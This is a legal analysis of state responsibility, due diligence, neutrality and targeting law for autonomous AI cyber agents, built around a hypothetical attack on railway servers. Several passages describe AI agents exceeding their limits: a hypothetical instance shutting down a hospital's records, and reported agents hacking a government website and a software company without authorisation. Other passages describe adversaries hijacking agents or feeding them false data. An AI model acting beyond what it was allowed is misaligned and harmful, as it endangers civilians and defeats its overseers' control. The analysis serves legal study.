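The meaning of "control" comes mainly from three judgments. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's government with American money, weapons, training and intelligence. Nicaragua argued that this support made all the contras' conduct attributable to the United States. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support, but refused to attribute the contras' violations of IHL to it. Attribution required proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the violations took place, and general support and the contras' dependence on it were not enough.

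The Yugoslavia tribunal disagreed in *Tadić* (1999). Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, faced some charges that applied only in an international armed conflict, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of the government in Belgrade. The Appeals Chamber asked whether Belgrade had overall control of the army, meaning that it helped plan and supervise the army's military operations as well as financing and equipping it. The Chamber found that it did, and convicted Tadić on those charges. For individuals and loosely organised groups, however, the tribunal still required specific instructions from the state or its public approval afterwards.

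In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), the International Court of Justice considered whether Serbia was responsible for the Bosnian Serb army's murder of more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. It held that the killings were not Serbia's acts, because the army was neither completely dependent on Serbia nor under its effective control during the massacre. It also held that Serbia had broken its separate duties to prevent and punish genocide. The Court rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility, but accepted that it might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international.

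Effective control is therefore the safer statement of the law on attribution, but it is hard to prove. Antunes, in *Artificial intelligence as a new actor of international security?*, writes that no non-state group has ever met the test. The International Law Commission reads *Nicaragua* a little differently. In its view, the court attributed a few individual acts to the United States because the United States had taken part in them and given directions.

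In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, Zigane would prefer the overall control test for armed groups that use AI. Zigane argues that opaque algorithms and weakening human control make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a violation, whereas its part in organising or planning the group's operations is easier to show. The practical point is sound, but opacity is a weaker reason for preferring overall control than it seems. The effective control test concerns a state's control over the people running an operation. State B could prove that State A chose the target, set the time and was able to call off the operation, even if State B didn't know why any instance of the software took a particular step. The missing evidence would more often be about dealings between people, as it was with the contras.

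The choice of test also affects which rules apply to the fighting. Suppose that State A and State B were not at war, and that an armed group inside State B ran the instances with State A's help in planning. If overall control is the right test for classification, the conflict could become international, and AP I would apply in full. A court could still find that the group's attack on a hospital was not State A's act, because State A lacked effective control of that operation. The two findings are compatible because classifying the conflict settles which rules apply, not who is responsible for breaking them.

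Under Article 11, private conduct becomes an act of the state if, and to the extent that, the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. In the *Tehran Hostages* case of 1980, the International Court of Justice found that Iran's leaders had done this when they endorsed the students' occupation of the US embassy and decided to prolong it. Praise alone does not amount to adoption, but the *Tallinn Manual* gives an example that does, in which a state deliberately uses its own cyber capabilities to shield a private group from counter-attack so that the group can continue its operation as an act of that state. A state may adopt some operations and disown others.

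### Does it matter that the agent chose the step?

None of these rules mentions software. Gaeta argues that they don't need to, at least where a state's armed forces launch an attack with an autonomous weapon. Gaeta writes mainly about physical weapons, but the steps carry over to software:

1. A state has no body and can act only through people.
2. A rule of law makes a person's conduct the state's. The rule does not require that the person caused the breach.
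3. Members of the armed forces are organs of the state, so an attack they launch is the state's act, whatever weapon they use.
4. An autonomous weapon remains a tool of the person who uses it, even if that person cannot foresee what it will do.
5. The rules on unlawful attacks bind the parties to a conflict directly, whichever weapon they choose.

It follows that an engagement nobody intended is still the act of the state whose forces launched the attack. Gaeta takes the second premise from Roberto Ago, who drafted the Commission's early work on the subject and called attribution a "normative" operation unrelated to natural causality. The Commission's commentary agrees. The fifth premise is less obvious than it looks. Some treaties require states to make a ship's master rescue people in distress, and lawyers now debate whether that duty applies to a ship with no master on board. The rules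 on attacks do not work through an intermediary like the master, so they do not raise this problem.

Haataja reaches the same result for cyber agents by looking at human conduct before release. People in a state's organs choose, develop and launch the software, and those acts are the state's whether or not anyone supervises the software afterwards. Haataja argues that autonomy changes the form of human control but does not end it, because people exercised control when they set the goal and wrote the program. Haataja also considers what would happen if a state gave its agents legal personality, an idea that a 2016 report in the European Parliament raised for robots. The state would still be responsible for an agent that worked as one of its organs or exercised public powers, whatever the agent's status in domestic law.

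Haataja writes that a software agent cannot act contrary to its programming, so anything it does is incidental to its mission. That is true of a fixed script such as Stuxnet, but a language model can depart from an instruction without being programmed to do so. Haataja's conclusion about state organs still holds, because it depends on who released the agent. The argument is weaker for private operators under Article 8, where a court must decide whether an unwanted act was incidental to the task.

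Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, rejects Gaeta's second premise. For Boutin, attribution requires human conduct that caused or contributed to the breach. She therefore looks for a person with real influence over the outcome, and tests the idea on four kinds of system:

- Where an operator has genuine control, such as a soldier using an image-recognition aid while also watching the scene, the operator's conduct is enough.
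- Where a system works alone once someone has activated it, such as an air defence battery in automatic mode, the relevant conduct is that of the commanders or politicians who deployed it and set its limits.
- Where a system recommends targets too quickly for an operator to assess them properly, the decision to adopt the system may matter more than the operator's approval.
- Where a future system evolved and behaved beyond human control, the link to any person might be too weak. Boutin suggests that such a system could itself count as acting under the state's direction or control within Article 8, but she finds this troubling because it treats a machine as an independent agent.

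Gaeta replies that if a decision to deploy is a sufficient cause when a system works alone, it should also be sufficient when the system is more advanced, and that causation this broad adds nothing. Gaeta also points out that Article 7, which Boutin would apply to a machine that exceeded its instructions, does not extend to actors whom Article 8 covers.

Gaeta has the stronger textual argument, since the Commission deliberately left causation out of attribution. But the two disagree less than the exchange suggests. An officer who gives 2,000 instances a goal and limits is in much the same position as the commander who switches an air defence battery to automatic, so Boutin would also attribute the results to State A. She concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states. In practice, on Gaeta's view State B would have to prove only that State A's forces released the instance, while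 on Boutin's it might also have to identify the decision that contributed to the breach, and State A holds the records of its decisions.

Antunes starts instead from the idea in *Nicaragua* that the more autonomy a group has from a state, the less its conduct can be attributed to that state. The contras depended on American supplies, so they lacked what Antunes calls operational autonomy. But they decided for themselves how to use those supplies, and this functional autonomy prevented attribution. An agent that runs on its deployer's computers but picks its own steps looks similar, and Antunes fears that states could use "autonomous" agents to evade responsibility as they have used private military companies. Antunes also questions whether the word "autonomous" suits software, because the legal concept of autonomy developed for other purposes.

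This comparison conflicts with Gaeta's fourth premise. It works only if the agent, like the contras, is a separate actor whose relationship with the state must be proved. The contras could refuse an order, and a court could try them for their own crimes. A program can't bear responsibility in the state's place, so treating it as a separate actor would leave nobody responsible for its actions. That is a good reason to distinguish autonomy in the engineering sense from legal independence.

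Other recent writers mostly agree that the rules on state responsibility are adequate. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) finds conceptual difficulties for individual responsibility, but none unique to AI for state responsibility. *Responsabilidad internacional del Estado ante armas autónomas y ciberoperaciones* (Rodríguez Bustamante, 2026) argues that the problem is one of proof and proposes a "functional" reading of control that would include the design, training and supervision of the technology. This reading would help State B, but it is a proposal for developing the law, and it is in tension with *Nicaragua*, where the Court found that equipping and training the contras did not amount to control of their operations.

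### Five versions of the rail example

Suppose first that an instance follows its instructions. It disables the scheduling servers, touches nothing else and stops. State A's cyber command released it, so Article 4 attributes its act to State A. If the servers were a lawful target, State A has not breached any obligation.

Now suppose that the officer's limits excluded every system outside the railway's account, but the instance shut down a machine that also held the hospital's records. The shutdown is still State A's act. Article 4 is enough to establish this, because an organ of State A launched the operation. Lawyers often cite Article 7 here, but it covers people and bodies that exceed their authority, and every person in this case did as instructed. Article 7 would apply if a sergeant had removed the limits against orders, and State A would be responsible for that too.

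A hijacked instance is harder to attribute because there are two kinds of hijacking. In one, State B's defenders might take full control of an instance and use it to attack a port in a neutral country. The people directing that operation belong to State B, so Article 4 makes it State B's act, just as it would if State B fired shells from a captured gun. Releasing the software is still State A's act, and State A may have breached a duty if it left the instance easy to capture.

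State B might instead plant false data, so that the instance mistakes the hospital's server for a railway server and attacks it while still pursuing State A's goal. No one in State B has taken over the operation, so the better view is that the attack remains State A's. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation, because ordinary ways of manipulating AI systems are well documented and a state that fails to guard against them cannot easily call the result unforeseeable. This standard is sensible, but on Gaeta's account it belongs to the later question of whether State A broke a rule, since attribution does not depend on causation. State B's deception may also have broken rules that protect its own civilians.

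If the contractor runs the instances, attribution depends on the firm's legal position. If State A has brought the firm into its armed forces under military command, the firm is part of a state organ. If a statute empowers the firm to conduct offensive operations, Article 5 applies, and State A is responsible even when the firm exceeds its powers in that role. If the firm has a contract but no such statutory power, probably only Article 8 remains. That test would be met if State A instructed the firm, in the contract or through an officer, to disable the scheduling servers. Hannah Tonkin, an authority on private military companies whom Haataja cites, argues that it would also help State B to show that State A chose and planned the operation and supplied the equipment.

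Under Article 8, a state is responsible for unauthorised conduct only if the conduct was incidental to the mission. The *Tallinn Manual* describes a company under a state's effective control that loses access to its planned server and instead uses one in a third country, in breach of an obligation owed to that country. The state is responsible for the use of that server, but it would not be responsible if the company also copied a business rival's data from it. By the same reasoning, State A would be responsible if the contractor's instance disabled the hospital's system on its way to the railway's, but not if the firm had added a feature that locked the hospital's files and demanded a ransom for the firm's own profit.

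The volunteers' copies are the least likely to count as State A's. Sympathising with State A does not make the volunteers its agents, and merely giving them the software would not give it effective control over them. The *Tallinn Manual* says the same of a state that supplies malware that a private group later uses. The position would change if State A sent the volunteers a list of servers and a start time, because they would then be acting on its instructions. The overall control test would help State B less than Zigane's argument suggests, because *Tadić* reserved it for organised groups, and people who download a program in different countries may hardly know one another. State A may still have broken a duty of its own by failing to restrain the volunteers.

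A less obvious connection is technical. Suppose volunteers start their own copies of the agent, but each copy regularly contacts a server in State A's cyber command, which can change the copy's targets or switch it off. The *Tallinn Manual* describes effective control as including the ability to make parts of an operation happen and to order them to stop, which fits this case well. In *Nicaragua*, however, the court looked for control that the state had actually exercised. State B's claim would be strong if State A had sent new targets that night, and much weaker if State A had only kept an unused off switch.

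### When the supplier can still change the model

A supplier may have similar power over a model it has sold to an army, and in 2026 American courts considered whether that made a supplier a security risk. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on US administrative law, the dispute began when Anthropic refused to remove two restrictions on the use of its model, concerning lethal autonomous warfare and the surveillance of American citizens. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

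It did so under two statutes. According to Lawfare, one allows the government to exclude a company from Defense Department contracts, and the other potentially from all federal contracts. In its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) challenged the designation under the wider statute and pointed out that a California court had suspended the Defense Department designation on 26 March. At the hearing in May, the government argued that the military could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug at any time" because of its views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

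In August the California court ruled that the Defense Department designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The government told the Washington court that this ruling did not affect the wider designation because the two were separate actions that raised different issues, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the wider designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

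These cases concern American procurement law and free speech, so they do not settle any question of attribution, but they show that a government can regard a supplier's continuing influence as real and important. A supplier's influence depends largely on where the model runs. A company that hosts the model on its own computers can withdraw it or change its behaviour at once. If the army runs a copy on its own computers, the company can usually change it only through an update that the army installs.

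That influence would not relieve State A of responsibility for instances that its own forces released. Armies have long used weapons that other people designed, and Article 4 does not require a state to control every part of a weapon. If the supplier changed the model halfway through the night and the instances then disabled the hospital, the supplier's decision would be private conduct unless a state had ordered it. The attack would still be State A's, because its forces launched it. If the supplier's home government had ordered the change to cause the damage, that government could also be responsible, since the supplier would have acted on its instructions. The government's ordinary power to regulate the supplier would not be enough to make it responsible.

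The supplier's influence could matter more if a contractor ran the instances. State A might argue that it did not control the operation because the supplier could alter its central tool. That argument would probably fail if State A had told the contractor what to attack, since instructions are a separate ground for attribution under Article 8. It would be stronger if State B had to rely on control alone.

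### Attribution is not breach

After showing that the instance's act counts as State A's, State B must also show that the act broke a rule. Lawyers disagree about whether a state's intention matters under the rules on attacks.

One group holds that those rules implicitly allow honest and reasonable mistakes. On this view, if a commander takes sensible steps to verify a target and still hits a school, the state has not broken the ban on attacking civilians. Gaeta, who names Abhimanyu George Jain and Marko Milanović among those who discuss the idea, rejects it for many of the relevant rules, including that ban. For Gaeta, a mistake might keep the commander out of prison, but the state would still be responsible for attacking people it had no right to attack. AP I's wording that civilians "shall not be the object of attack" could support either side, because it might describe what the attacker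 aimed at or what the attack struck.

If the law does allow honest mistakes, a court would have to decide whose mistake counts. A program's wrong classification of a server is not an honest belief, so the court would have to examine whether the officer reasonably relied on the program. That would depend on how State A tested the program, what limits State A set and what it knew about earlier errors. The excuse is less convincing when an officer releases many instances. Suppose tests had shown that one instance in 500 mistook a civilian server for a military one. An officer who released 2,000 instances should have expected about four such errors, even if nobody could predict which servers they would affect.

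State A might instead plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply. Under Article 23, a state can't use this excuse if its own conduct contributed to the situation or if it had assumed the risk. Gaeta doubts that a malfunctioning weapon could easily meet these conditions. A state that releases software whose steps it can't predict has probably assumed the risk that some will be wrong, particularly if it has already complained in court that the supplier might change the model. Even if the plea succeeded, State A might still have to pay for the hospital's losses, because Article 27 leaves the question of compensation open.

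## What must a state do about agents that are not its own?

State B may never prove that the volunteers acted for State A. But suppose many of them live in State C, which has stayed out of the war. If State C knew what they were doing and let them carry on, State B could still have a claim against it. State C did not release the software, so the claim would concern its own failure to stop people on its territory.

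### A duty of effort

The leading case is *Corfu Channel*. In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel closely, must have known about the mines and warned nobody. The Court ruled that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

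Lawyers call this duty due diligence, and it predates the case. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, begins its history of the duty with the 1928 *Island of Palmas* arbitration, which treated it as a consequence of a state's sovereignty over its territory.

The duty requires a state to take the steps reasonably open to it. A state that takes them has not broken the duty if the harm still happens. But a state that does nothing can't defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed. The Court rejected that defence in *Bosnian Genocide* when it considered Serbia's duty to prevent the killings. State C therefore could not excuse inaction by saying that the volunteers would have moved their copies elsewhere.

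### When the duty begins

A state generally has to act only when it knows of the operation, it can do something about it, and the harm to another state's rights is sufficiently serious. Governments describe each of these conditions a little differently in the national positions collected in *Due diligence*, a page from CCDCOE, the research centre behind the *Tallinn Manual*.

Austria, the Netherlands and Norway consider what a state should have known as well as what it knew. Norway adds that a state is more likely to meet this test if the operation used well-known, easily detected malware. New Zealand, in *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace*, would require actual knowledge if a binding duty exists at all. The African Union points out, following *Corfu Channel*, that control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge of what happens there.

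On the first night, State C probably had no reason to know about copies running on home computers, unless the volunteers had recruited openly. Once State B sends it the addresses of those computers, State C knows about that night's operation and knows that the same people can run the same software again the next day.

Canada does not expect a state with limited technical means to detect an operation, but does expect it to respond once aware. Austria thinks every state must maintain a minimum ability to act. The Netherlands holds that the harm need not be physical, and Denmark excludes inconvenience and minor disruption. The Czech Republic mentions serious consequences for medical facilities, so the loss of a hospital's records would probably count as sufficient harm.

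### Agents that finish before officials respond

Due diligence developed around dangers that lasted long enough for officials to act, such as mines in a channel or fumes from a smelter. The quickest agent in the AI Security Institute's tests needed only hours, and a diplomatic note could easily take longer than that to reach the responsible official.

States therefore have to do much of the work earlier. Costa Rica says a diligent state might have measures such as cybercrime laws, an emergency response team and national contact points. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) proposes that governments also approve some responses in advance. If an agent crossed an agreed threshold, the company hosting it could immediately revoke its access, isolate the machines it was using or suspend it. Public authorities would take over if that was not enough, and nobody could enter another country's systems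 without government authorisation.

This is a policy proposal, and no treaty requires it. But Austria describes due diligence as a standard that may change with technology and risks. If many states adopted such schemes, a wealthy state without one would find it harder to argue that it had done what was reasonable.

Okwori (2026) goes further in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, arguing that due diligence in cyberspace should include a duty to monitor networks. Most governments that have addressed the point disagree. Austria, the Czech Republic, Norway and New Zealand all reject a general duty to monitor, and so did the UN's group of government experts in 2021, as UNIDIR notes. Okwori acknowledges that monitoring raises privacy concerns.

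The proposal does respond to a real problem, which is that if only actual knowledge counts, a government can avoid duties by not looking for hostile agents. The "should have known" standard reduces that incentive. In July, Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, told the International Law Commission that the more technological capability a state has, the more it should be expected to know. By that reasoning, EU governments would find it harder to plead ignorance if they adopted the real-time monitoring strategy that Csernatoni and Pawlak recommend.

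Ireland's position seems the most workable. It requires a state to take feasible steps to prevent a seriously harmful operation if the state knows of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend one, but it does not expect the state to watch everything. State C could notice a public appeal for volunteers without inspecting anyone's traffic.

### Binding rule or voluntary norm?

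Governments disagree about whether this duty is law in cyberspace. CCDCOE names twelve states that endorse a binding duty, including Australia, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The African Union took the same view in a 2024 common position. Estonia argues that without the duty, international law would leave victims defenceless against operations from other countries. Norway and Japan value it because it lets a victim hold the territorial state to account even when nobody can attribute the operation.

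*Drawing the Cyber Baseline* counts Argentina, Israel and Britain as having explicitly rejected a due diligence obligation. Israel objects that due diligence developed largely in environmental law, where the state can usually oversee the polluting plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. It sees voluntary cooperation between computer emergency response teams, but no general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. The United States says it has not identified such a practice either. Britain relies on the fact that states have called the principle a non-binding norm, as they did in a 2015 UN expert report.

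Canada is often placed in this group, including by Okwori, but it is still studying the matter. It considers that agreement on a voluntary norm does not exclude a binding rule on the same subject, which is a good answer to the British argument. Britain won *Corfu Channel* on the general rule, so the disagreement is over whether a general rule extends to new technology automatically or only after states have applied it there. Israel's point about oversight is also weaker for agents that run on a few large commercial clouds, since a government can regulate those companies much as it regulates a power plant.

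The two camps differ less once someone has notified the territorial state, so State C would then face much the same expectation from either. The United States says that a notified state "must take reasonable steps". New Zealand is not yet convinced that a binding duty exists, but it expects a notified state to respond in proportion to its capacity.

If State C failed to act, State B's options would depend on whether the duty is binding. If it is, State B could demand reparation for the omission and, on the Danish and Swiss view, take countermeasures. If it is voluntary, State B could respond only with unfriendly but lawful acts, unless State C had broken some other rule. France, which treats the duty as binding, says that breaking it cannot justify the use of force.

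The International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme in 2025. According to UNIDIR, the Commission's special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledges in her first report that the duty's legal character is unclear, and the report may lead to work on the duty's use in cyberspace. The Commission will probably take years to reach an answer.

### The duty to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict

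States that reject a cyber rule still have a treaty obligation in wartime. Under Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, every party undertakes "to respect and to ensure respect for" them in all circumstances. Parties to Additional Protocol I make the same promise about its rules. The duty to respect covers a state's armed forces and anyone else whose conduct is attributable to the state. The duty to ensure respect also covers people whose conduct is not attributable to it. For them, as under the cyber rule, the state must make an effort to secure compliance.

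Applied to autonomous agents, the second duty would have consequences for three groups:

- **Companies.** A state should make sure that firms developing agents for war know the relevant rules. Depending on its influence over them, it may also have to regulate the development or transfer of agents that nobody could use lawfully.
- **Volunteers.** A state should teach civilian hackers the rules and suppress violations. For the gravest ones it must search for suspects and either prosecute or extradite them.
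- **States that receive agents.** A supplying state should monitor how the recipient uses them. If the recipient breaks the law, the supplier should attach conditions, cut back its support or end it, including finance, training and intelligence.

The first two are fairly conventional because they concern people under the state's own authority. The ICRC and the Geneva Academy have published recommendations for governments and technology companies on limiting civilian involvement in hostilities, according to Digital Watch's *ICRC and Geneva Academy publish joint report on civilian involvement*.

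The third duty is disputed. Most lawyers accept that a state must not encourage violations by others, as the International Court of Justice held against the United States in *Nicaragua*. The ICRC reads Article 1 more broadly, as a duty to use whatever influence a state has over the parties to a conflict. Supporters cite the Court's 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, which found that all parties to the Fourth Geneva Convention had to ensure Israel's compliance. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, rejected the broad reading in 2016, although he said the United States promotes compliance as a matter of policy. Other critics argue that the negotiators in 1949 mainly had in mind each state's own population.

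The dispute matters less for a state that keeps supplying agents after learning that the recipient uses them against hospitals. Even on the narrow reading, that state may be responsible for aiding a wrongful act. Oyarzábal wants the Commission to examine how due diligence relates to the rule on aiding wrongful acts, citing arms transfers as a practical reason.

State A also has duties regarding the volunteers' copies. It must not encourage the volunteers to break the law, and it must do what it can about any who live in its territory. If State A's server can switch the copies off, State B can probably base its claim better on the duty to ensure respect than on attribution, because an unused off switch is strong evidence that State A could have stopped the attack but only weak evidence that State A directed it.

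### Neutral states and their data centres

The law of neutrality adds duties for states that stay out of a war between other states. Its main treaties date from 1907, but lawyers still apply them. *Sinking a Warship in a Neutral Port* (Schmitt and McLaughlin, 2026) concludes that Ukraine violated neutrality law when it sank the Russian warship *Merkury* in a Libyan port. Warring states may not fight in neutral territory, even when the target is clearly military, as a warship is.

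According to *Non-Participation in Armed Conflict*, it is undisputed that neutrality is relevant to cyber conflict, although cyberspace has led to departures from the old rules on neutral territory and neutral diligence. *Cyber Warfare (2014)* treats the 1907 texts as expressing general principles, because their drafters could not have had computer networks in mind.

On the prevailing view, a neutral state must not knowingly let a belligerent (a party to the war) use computer infrastructure on its territory for hostile purposes. This too is a duty of effort. The neutral state must also treat both sides alike. For example, the Netherlands says a state would breach neutrality if it denied one belligerent access to its IT systems but not the other. A provider's automatic shut-off would therefore have to apply to both State A's and State B's agents.

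The main exception is Article 8 of Hague Convention V, which does not require a neutral state to stop belligerents from using its telegraph and telephone cables, even privately owned ones. This rule suits ordinary internet traffic well enough, because data crosses borders by routes that nobody chose for military reasons and the neutral state can rarely tell what the data contains.

An agent fits the Article 8 exception less easily, because it does more than carry a message. Article 2 of the same convention forbids belligerents to move munitions across neutral territory, and lawyers disagree about whether malicious code in transit is more like a telegram or a shell. The exception is harder to invoke if an instance copies itself onto a server in a neutral country and works from there, since State A is then using the server as a base. State A might also rent computing power in a neutral data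 centre, run the model there and send only its commands to State B's network. The traffic would look like communication, but the software would be choosing its targets on neutral soil. The better view is that Article 8 covers none of this computing, and that a neutral state that learns of it must try to stop it.

The cloud that holds the scheduling servers could be in a neutral country, State D. This is realistic: Baldoni recalls that Ukraine moved critical government data and services into commercial clouds abroad. If State A attacked the servers, it would be attacking machines on neutral territory, which it normally may not do even if they are a military objective. Switzerland's position, reproduced by CCDCOE, is that belligerents may not damage the data networks of neutral countries. CCDCOE also reports that the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought states would probably tolerate trivial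 spill-over from an otherwise lawful attack, but that does not help an attacker whose target is inside the neutral country.

State A should first ask State D to end State B's military use of the cloud. It is uncertain whether State D must agree. Scheduling troop trains is a military activity, but State B bought the service from a private company, and neutral states do not have to stop their companies from selling supplies to a belligerent. If State D had a duty to act and failed to do so, the *Tallinn Manual* would allow State A to take the steps needed to counter State B's use of the cloud. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* warns that strikes on data centres in neutral states could widen a conflict.

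If the data centre is in State B, the law of neutrality does not apply, but State B must do what is feasible to separate military servers from civilian ones. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, stress that peacetime decisions about where to build data centres and how to protect them may determine the later risk to civilians.

### What states may expect of model suppliers

International law has dealt with dangerous commercial products before. In 1862 a private English shipyard built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, which was fighting the United States. American diplomats warned the British government, which acted too late to stop the ship from leaving. In 1872 an arbitral tribunal found that Britain had failed to exercise due diligence and awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage that the *Alabama* and other ships had done.

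The 1907 rules, which preserve a distinction from that dispute, require a neutral to use the means it has to stop anyone from fitting out a warship on its territory for a belligerent, but do not require it to ban arms exports. A supplier that adapts agents for State A's attack and runs them on its own computers resembles a shipyard fitting out a warship, while one that sells State A a general-purpose model is closer to an arms exporter. A supplier that keeps updating a model it has sold would fall somewhere between the two. No court seems to have applied this analogy to software.

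Recent incidents show why the supplier's home state matters even in peacetime. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), by Tsvetelina van Benthem, describes how OpenAI's agents compromised the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. Nothing suggests that these were acts of the United States. But on its stated view, the United States would have to take reasonable steps if Australia notified it of continuing harm. It also has far more power over a company in California than over an anonymous hacker.

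Those steps have to work through domestic law, because the duties described here bind states, not companies. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in legal liability remain, especially for model developers. A government could reasonably require suppliers to keep records, answer credible warnings at any hour and suspend an agent that is causing harm. Baldoni argues for giving hosts this role because they may be able to monitor, restrict or stop an agent directly, which governments often can't.

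The United States is also giving companies a more active role. A White House memorandum of August 2026 will let vetted firms carry out specified cyber-surveillance against foreign criminal organisations, with written government approval for each operation. Bearman (2026) argues in *AI-Cyber Operations* that government and industry must create appropriate safeguards for the country to lead in AI cyber operations. Approving each operation makes it easier to see who authorised what, and harder for Washington to describe an approved intrusion as purely private conduct, particularly if officials chose the target.

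Suppliers can do much less about copies that the volunteers run on their own computers. State C would have to act against the volunteers themselves or have their internet providers disconnect them.

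## How can agents tell military from civilian targets on shared networks?

Even if State B proves that the instance in the hospital's records was State A's, State B must still show that State A broke a rule on choosing targets. Most of those rules apply only to an "attack". If switching off a server without damaging it is not an attack, those rules may not stop State A from disabling civilian systems with software, even though they would prohibit bombing them.

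### When does disabling a system count as an attack?

Under AP I, an act can be an attack because its effects are violent, even if its means are not. Releasing poison gas is an example. States and scholars dispute whether this covers cyber operations that stop a system from working without breaking anything, which are far more common than those that injure people or damage objects. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that operations against energy infrastructure in recent wars have cut off power to hundreds of thousands of people.

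*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) identifies 24 states whose published positions mention the term "attack"; most governments have not addressed it. Of the 24, six define an attack by physical harm, 12 accept that loss of function can be enough, and six leave the question open.

Israel makes the fullest case for requiring physical damage. It notes that armies have long jammed radios, and governments have imposed sanctions and seized property, without anyone treating these acts as attacks. It sees no special rule for computers that would change this. In its view, loss of function counts as an attack only if it results from physical damage or leads to it, as when someone cuts the power to a military airfield and expects an aircraft to crash. Denmark also looks for injury, death or physical damage.

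Biggio and Kastelic group Australia, Britain, the Czech Republic and New Zealand together because those states compare cyber operations with the effects of conventional weapons. The states' wording is looser than Israel's, since the effects of bombing a power station include power cuts. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* lists New Zealand with the states that accept loss of function, because New Zealand's position mentions that phrase.

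Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan and Slovenia are among the states that accept that a cyber operation can be an attack if it causes loss of function, though their terms differ. France counts an operation as an attack if the target can no longer provide its service, even temporarily, and the other side has to do something to restore it, such as reinstalling a network. It excludes flooding a propaganda website with traffic, which it compares to jamming a broadcast. Costa Rica does not require that the other side act to restore the service, and it counts any disabling of a computer as an attack, including by ransomware that the victim could later reverse.

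The ICRC treats any operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack, whatever the means. It argues partly from the wording of AP I, which refers to the "neutralization" of military objectives as well as their destruction. That wording would be odd if neutralising something were never an attack. Israel could reply that armies have always neutralised positions by violent means, such as shelling the ground around them. Ireland's argument from the treaty's purpose is harder to answer. If causing a loss of function never counted as an attack, an operation that made a country's banking or electricity network useless might escape the main rules that protect civilians.

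Published positions therefore lean towards loss of function, but 12 states are too few to settle customary law. The United States has not committed itself. It tells states to consider both kinetic and non-kinetic effects but does not say how much of either is enough.

Operations below the threshold still have limits. Article 48 of AP I requires the parties to direct their "operations", not only their attacks, against military objectives, and CCDCOE's *Military objectives* therefore applies distinction to such operations. Biggio and Kastelic say the same at one point, but in a later scenario they suggest that distinction would not apply on the restrictive view. The wording of Article 48 favours their earlier statement. Commanders must also take constant care to spare civilians. Israel accepts that parties cannot "blatantly disregard" harm to civilians, according to the text of its position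 in UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal database.

However, the ban on excessive incidental harm and the detailed precautions no longer apply. A state that requires physical damage for an operation to count as an attack could disable an army's payroll system, knowing that this would also take a civilian bank offline, without having to weigh the harm to the bank's customers against the military gain.

The disagreement is narrower for hospitals. Several states, including Finland, Norway, Switzerland and the United States, count foreseeable indirect harm when they decide whether an operation is an attack. If State A should have expected patients to die because doctors could not see their records, its operation would be an attack even for a state that requires physical harm for an attack. Medical services also have special protection, which applies whether or not an operation is an attack.

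### Is data an object?

AP I protects civilian "objects", and a second disagreement is over whether data counts as one when an operation deletes or alters it. Israel and Denmark hold that data is not an object because it is neither visible nor tangible, and CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* lists Chile with them. The phrase "visible and tangible" comes from a 1987 ICRC commentary, which was not discussing computers and seems to use the phrase to distinguish a thing from the aim of an operation.

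Biggio and Kastelic count only 11 states that have addressed whether data is an object. Seven treat at least some data as one, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany. The argument for this view, according to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, is that an enemy can attack and destroy data just as it can a physical thing. The ICRC calls the question unresolved but warns that there would be a serious gap if the law did not protect essential civilian data, such as medical files, tax records, bank accounts and voter lists.

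Some experts would protect only essential data. Others distinguish content, such as a patient's file, from the code that makes a system run. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), an account of a workshop of military and academic experts, argues that testing whether data is essential is impractical because nobody could determine when a record stops being essential. Such a test would be especially hard for an agent to apply. An agent newly arrived on a server might mistake a ten-year-old land register for an abandoned archive.

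Medical records are again a special case. Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, notes that participants in discussions so far have recognised that the rules protecting particular objects and activities also protect the data they rely on. State A therefore could not order its agents to wipe the hospital's records, even if it agreed with Israel that data in general is not an object.

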